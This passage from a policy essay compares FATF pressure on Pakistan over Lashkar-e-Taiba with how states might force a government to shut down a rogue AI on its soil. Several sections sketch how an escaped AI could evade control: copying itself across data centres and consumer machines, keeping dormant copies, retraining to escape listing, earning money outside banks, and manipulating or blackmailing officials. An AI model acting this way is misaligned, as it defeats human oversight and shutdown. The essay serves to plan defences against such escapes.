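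On the other hand, LeT mostly spared the Pakistani state, whereas a rogue AI is a danger to everyone, including its host. A government that understood this would have good reason to shut the system down even without outside pressure. But it would probably believe it had the AI under control, and an AI waiting for a better moment to act would also seem to be under control.

A threat also has to be believable before the host makes its choice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that the United States commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions if a state steals the weights of an American model, which are the numbers needed to run it on any sufficiently powerful computers. The detailed plan would be largely secret, and the public version deliberately less specific. The FATF was more open in October 2019, when it published both its threat to Pakistan and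 the deadline. Pakistan's progress then sped up, which suggests that naming a date helps, even if lenient reviewers account for some of it.

### Items that an outsider can check

Most of Pakistan's plan covered actions that leave a record, such as fines, arrests and verdicts. The plan worked less well on items about who controlled a place. For example, the FATF accepted Pakistan's work on the groups' facilities, but the funeral at Muridke in 2025 suggested that LeT still had access to the campus there.

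The table gives hypothetical AI counterparts for five of Pakistan's items.

| Pakistan's plan | Counterpart for AI | What an inspector could see | What the inspector could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish unlicensed money brokers | License large data centres | Buildings, power use, chip purchases | Smaller sites |
| Make banks check their customers | Make cloud companies check theirs | Customer files, refused accounts | Front companies |
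| Freeze listed persons' assets | Cut a listed AI off from computers | Machines switched off | Machines nobody reported |
| Take over the groups' schools and clinics | Put the AI's data centre under new managers | Staff lists, access records | The old managers' influence |
| Convict senior leaders | Delete the weights | Wiped storage | Earlier copies |

Inspectors could probably check licences and customer files about as well as the FATF's reviewers checked bank fines, but deletion would be harder to verify. Bhuttavi's death in a Punjab prison left LeT with one leader fewer, whereas wiping a model from one disk does not show that no copies remain on others. Somebody could also retrain a copy until it no longer matched the description on a list, much as JuD changed its name.

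The FATF also knew whom its demands concerned, because the UN had already listed Saeed and LeT by name. No Security Council list names an AI system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that states have a duty to protect people from AI, because a state that fails to protect civilians from killings by non-state actors may in some cases breach international law. This argument gives a demand to act against a rogue AI some legal basis, though a much weaker one than a binding UN listing.

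Governments have done little of the necessary groundwork. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that traditional defence planning deals with human opponents, not with an AI system that directs itself. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) write in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that there is no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no common framework for analysing such incidents.

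Even the culprit might be unknown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Current and former officials and analysts played the US National Security Council during a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Their preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, such as against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They could not do both. An international body would also have to identify the culprit before it could list a host, and if it accused the wrong state it might lose a partner it needed.

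### The host's power over the AI

Pakistan could always lock up Hafiz Saeed when it chose to. If an AI runs in one data centre that the government controls, stopping it should be easier than arresting a popular preacher like Saeed, since officials can cut the power. A government can also act through a company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein. Such an order works only if the company obeys and knows where its models are running.

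An AI that has spread is much harder to stop, and many of the RAND players thought an effective response might then be nearly impossible. They rated the US government's ability to shut down robots, vehicles and other connected machines as poor, and noted that it would need help from manufacturers, some of them foreign. Most states that might host such an AI have fewer specialists than the United States, and a financial penalty cannot give them an ability they lack. Pakistan's case offers little guidance here because its delays seem to have come more from reluctance than from incapacity.

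*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three options the United States could try alone against an AI that had spread worldwide, and found none reliable. High-altitude nuclear explosions might damage electronics, but covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, and other nuclear powers might mistake the first for an attack. A global internet shutdown would face formidable technical barriers, and AI tools for hunting the rogue system are still speculative.

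The study left out the local measures a host government could carry out, such as cutting power to data centres. Because the alternatives are so bad, a host's cooperation is very valuable even if the host can only partly solve the problem.

The AI could also influence the state sheltering it. Saeed had a following that politicians had to consider, but he did not draft Pakistan's replies to the FATF. An AI that advised ministers might help draft such replies, and it could shape what the ministers knew about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that an unleashed AI might blackmail or manipulate its opponents, and officials with access to its power supply would be obvious targets.

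### Chips, electricity and money

Cutting off LeT's money was never likely to stop its attacks, because they cost so little. A powerful AI has larger and more visible needs. It runs on specialised chips from a few manufacturers, uses a lot of electricity and sits in buildings that are hard to hide if they are large. Outsiders can see these needs and cut off the supplies. On this point, more than any other, pressure is more promising against an AI than against LeT.

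*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models pressure on the AI itself, through fines, limits on electricity and computing power, or loss of internet access. In the model, even an AI that gives no weight to human welfare obeys the law if the threat is credible, because it then loses least by trading for what it needs. The threat is credible only if carrying it out hurts people less than the harm it prevents, and the result applies to a moderately powerful AI, not to one that can resist. If a state shelters the AI, the outside world must credibly threaten the state, and the state must credibly threaten the AI.

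This pressure has gaps, though, partly because a model needs only modest computing power to run. Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated AI may have distributed itself across consumer systems that authorities cannot easily target. Somani and colleagues think containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and they recommend that governments track computing power. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, governments cannot remove every copy without closing most data centres, which is not a viable option.

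The need for large sites may also shrink. If running costs fell tenfold every two years, as training costs do in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, they would fall by a factor of about 150 over Pakistan's 52 months on the grey list. A system that needed a large data centre when its host was put on the list might need only a few machines by the time the host came off it.

Banks would probably matter less than they did for Pakistan, because an AI might earn money online and hold it outside the banking system, as some criminals do. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, about 70 per cent of rogue AIs only earn money, and they spend most of it on more computers. Freezing bank accounts could slow such an AI down, but its money is useful only if somebody will sell it computing power.

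### Partial compliance

Pakistan never complied fully, but partial compliance was probably still worth having. A group has more trouble raising money when its founder is in prison and its charities have lost their bank accounts, even if it can still mount an attack, and each further arrest or closure helps a little more.

With AI, the value of a partial effort depends on the kind of system. Gruetzemacher sorts rogue AIs by how capable they are and how deeply they have spread, which gives four cases. The first three are fairly encouraging for a policy of pressure:

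- **A weak system that has not spread.** The host can switch it off.
- **A swarm of many modest copies.** Closing nine-tenths of them might remove roughly nine-tenths of the harm, much as arresting hawala brokers reduces illegal transfers.
- **A highly capable system that has only just escaped.** It still depends on a few identifiable computers, so closing one site could end the danger, but only if the host acts quickly.
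- **A highly capable system that has spread widely.** Partial compliance may achieve little beyond a delay.

If a host in the last situation closed 26 of its 27 data centres, it would have met 96 per cent of the demand, but the AI could start again from the one that remained. Gruetzemacher expects that dormant copies could restart once authorities relax their measures, unless the authorities have removed the threat first. Taking a state off a list relaxes measures in this way. Pakistan's next full inspection may come seven years after it left the grey list, but a state that had sheltered an AI would have to be inspected without a gap.

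The number of host states also matters. Pressure on Pakistan alone made sense because most of LeT's leaders, schools and donors were there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which a rogue AI copies itself to rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people, after which governments delete every copy. This would require every state with a copy on its soil to take part, since one uncooperative state would undo the work of all the others. Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could manage a widely spread system without foreign cooperation or breaches of other states' sovereignty.

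### Twenty months and fifty-two months

Pakistan first convicted Saeed 20 months after it was grey-listed, and it left the list after 52 months. For comparison with the pace of AI progress, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

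| Period in Pakistan's case | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one FATF meeting to the next | 4 | 1.1 | About 2 times |
| Ultimatum of October 2019 to Saeed's first conviction | 4 | 1.1 | About 2 times |
| Listing to Saeed's first conviction | 20 | 5.6 | About 47 times |
| Listing to exit | 52 | 14 | About 22,000 times |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast. In METR's latest results, public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 47 gives about seven months of full-time work, and multiplying it by 22,000 gives about 300 years. It is hard to say what a single 300-year task would be, let alone test a model on one.

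The doubling time is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the estimate changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A change of that size would still leave five or six doublings before Saeed's conviction and 13 to 16 before the exit. The task lengths are less certain. A systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is a little over four months of progress at METR's rate.

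It is less clear how well the measure reflects real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates derived from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too long for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. That gap equals 18 or 19 months of progress at METR's rate, nearly as long as Pakistan took to convict Saeed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models lag on work that needs judgement. METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful.

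*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. The doubling time could therefore shorten while a host state is still negotiating its action plan.

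The table also does not describe the rogue AI itself. A copy that escapes today does not improve just because laboratories release better models. It has to train itself, which takes computing power and risks exposure, or get hold of a newer model. The people hunting it can use the new models, so a delay might help them. The doublings in the table are a better guide to how much the host, its rivals and the inspectors will have changed by the time a case closes, and rules written at the start of a case as long as Pakistan's 52 months would be badly out of date by the end.

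Much of Pakistan's delay was avoidable. The FATF negotiated the action plan only after deciding to list the country, but states could agree on action items for AI before any crisis. Standing duties can work quickly. For example, Pakistan issued orders the day after the UN list changed. A duty to cut off a listed AI could produce orders as quickly, but carrying them out might be harder, because Pakistan's banks only had to search for names.

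### A trading state

Financial pressure is most likely to work on a state that deliberately shelters a rogue AI if that state depends on foreign lenders as much as Pakistan did in 2019. Such a state would also have to import its chips, so banks, lenders and chip suppliers could jointly put pressure on it. It could comply much faster than Pakistan did, because closing a data centre requires no trial or appeal.

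Pakistan's record also suggests how such a government might cheat. It would close the site that inspectors knew about and let them film the empty racks, while its intelligence service kept a copy of the AI. Unlike LeT, which was smaller after the trials, the hidden AI would be complete and would need only machines to run on. The pressure would still have helped, because the AI would have lost its large data centre and could not easily train a successor. Inspectors would have to keep monitoring the country's chip imports and electricity use long after the listing ended.

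If the country hosted the AI because it was too weak to remove it, a listing could do harm. A government that expects to be punished for what it finds has a reason not to look, and sending engineers would help a willing government more than threatening it.

### A state that is already cut off

North Korea and Iran already face counter-measures, so the FATF has no heavier penalty left for them. Iran has endured full counter-measures for almost seven years. An AI that brought in money would be worth more to such a state than to Pakistan, which has more other ways to earn it.

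Isolation does limit what the state can offer an AI. *Think tank warns that North Korea could use Western cloud services* (midian182) reports that sanctions have restricted North Korea's hardware imports and held back its AI work. The think tank worried that North Korea would rent computing power from Western companies instead. A rogue AI under North Korean protection might then run mostly on computers in other countries, and the useful pressure would be on cloud companies, which do respond to governments. The premise about chips and electricity could therefore hold even though the premise about world finance fails.

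Other governments could, for example, offer the host relief from some sanctions in exchange for the AI, although that would reward it for sheltering the AI. They could also use force, and some governments claim a right to attack an armed group on another state's soil if that state is unwilling or unable to deal with the group. India struck Muridke in 2025, but LeT was reportedly rebuilding there within months. An air strike on a data centre would destroy the machines but not any copy of the AI elsewhere.

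### A major power

The FATF's treatment of Russia shows how far such a body will go against a large country. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the FATF took away its leadership roles in June 2022, and that October barred it from project teams and from taking part in the regional bodies as an FATF member. The FATF has never put Russia on the black list. Western governments imposed much heavier sanctions, and Russia went on fighting. A threat of grey-listing would be very unlikely to make Russia give up an AI that it considered a military asset.

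A rogue AI might well appear first in the United States or China, where the leading developers are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risk of "rogue deployment" by AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all American companies. If one of those agents escaped control, the first host would be the United States, which has more influence than any other country over the world's banks and chips.

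Foreign governments have already had trouble with a chatbot whose owner could have changed it at any time, which is a much simpler case than a rogue AI. In December 2025 Grok, made by the American company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it and other governments opened investigations, but Just Security argues that nobody effectively stopped it, or could have without coordination between countries.

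The RAND exercise suggests seeking a major power's cooperation instead of putting financial pressure on it. The players who believed they faced a rogue AI wanted China's help at once, and it is hard to sanction a government while asking it to open its networks. Vermeer likewise concludes that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis. A major power that had lost control of its own model would need foreign help to find the copies, but the risk of being listed would give it a reason to hide the escape.
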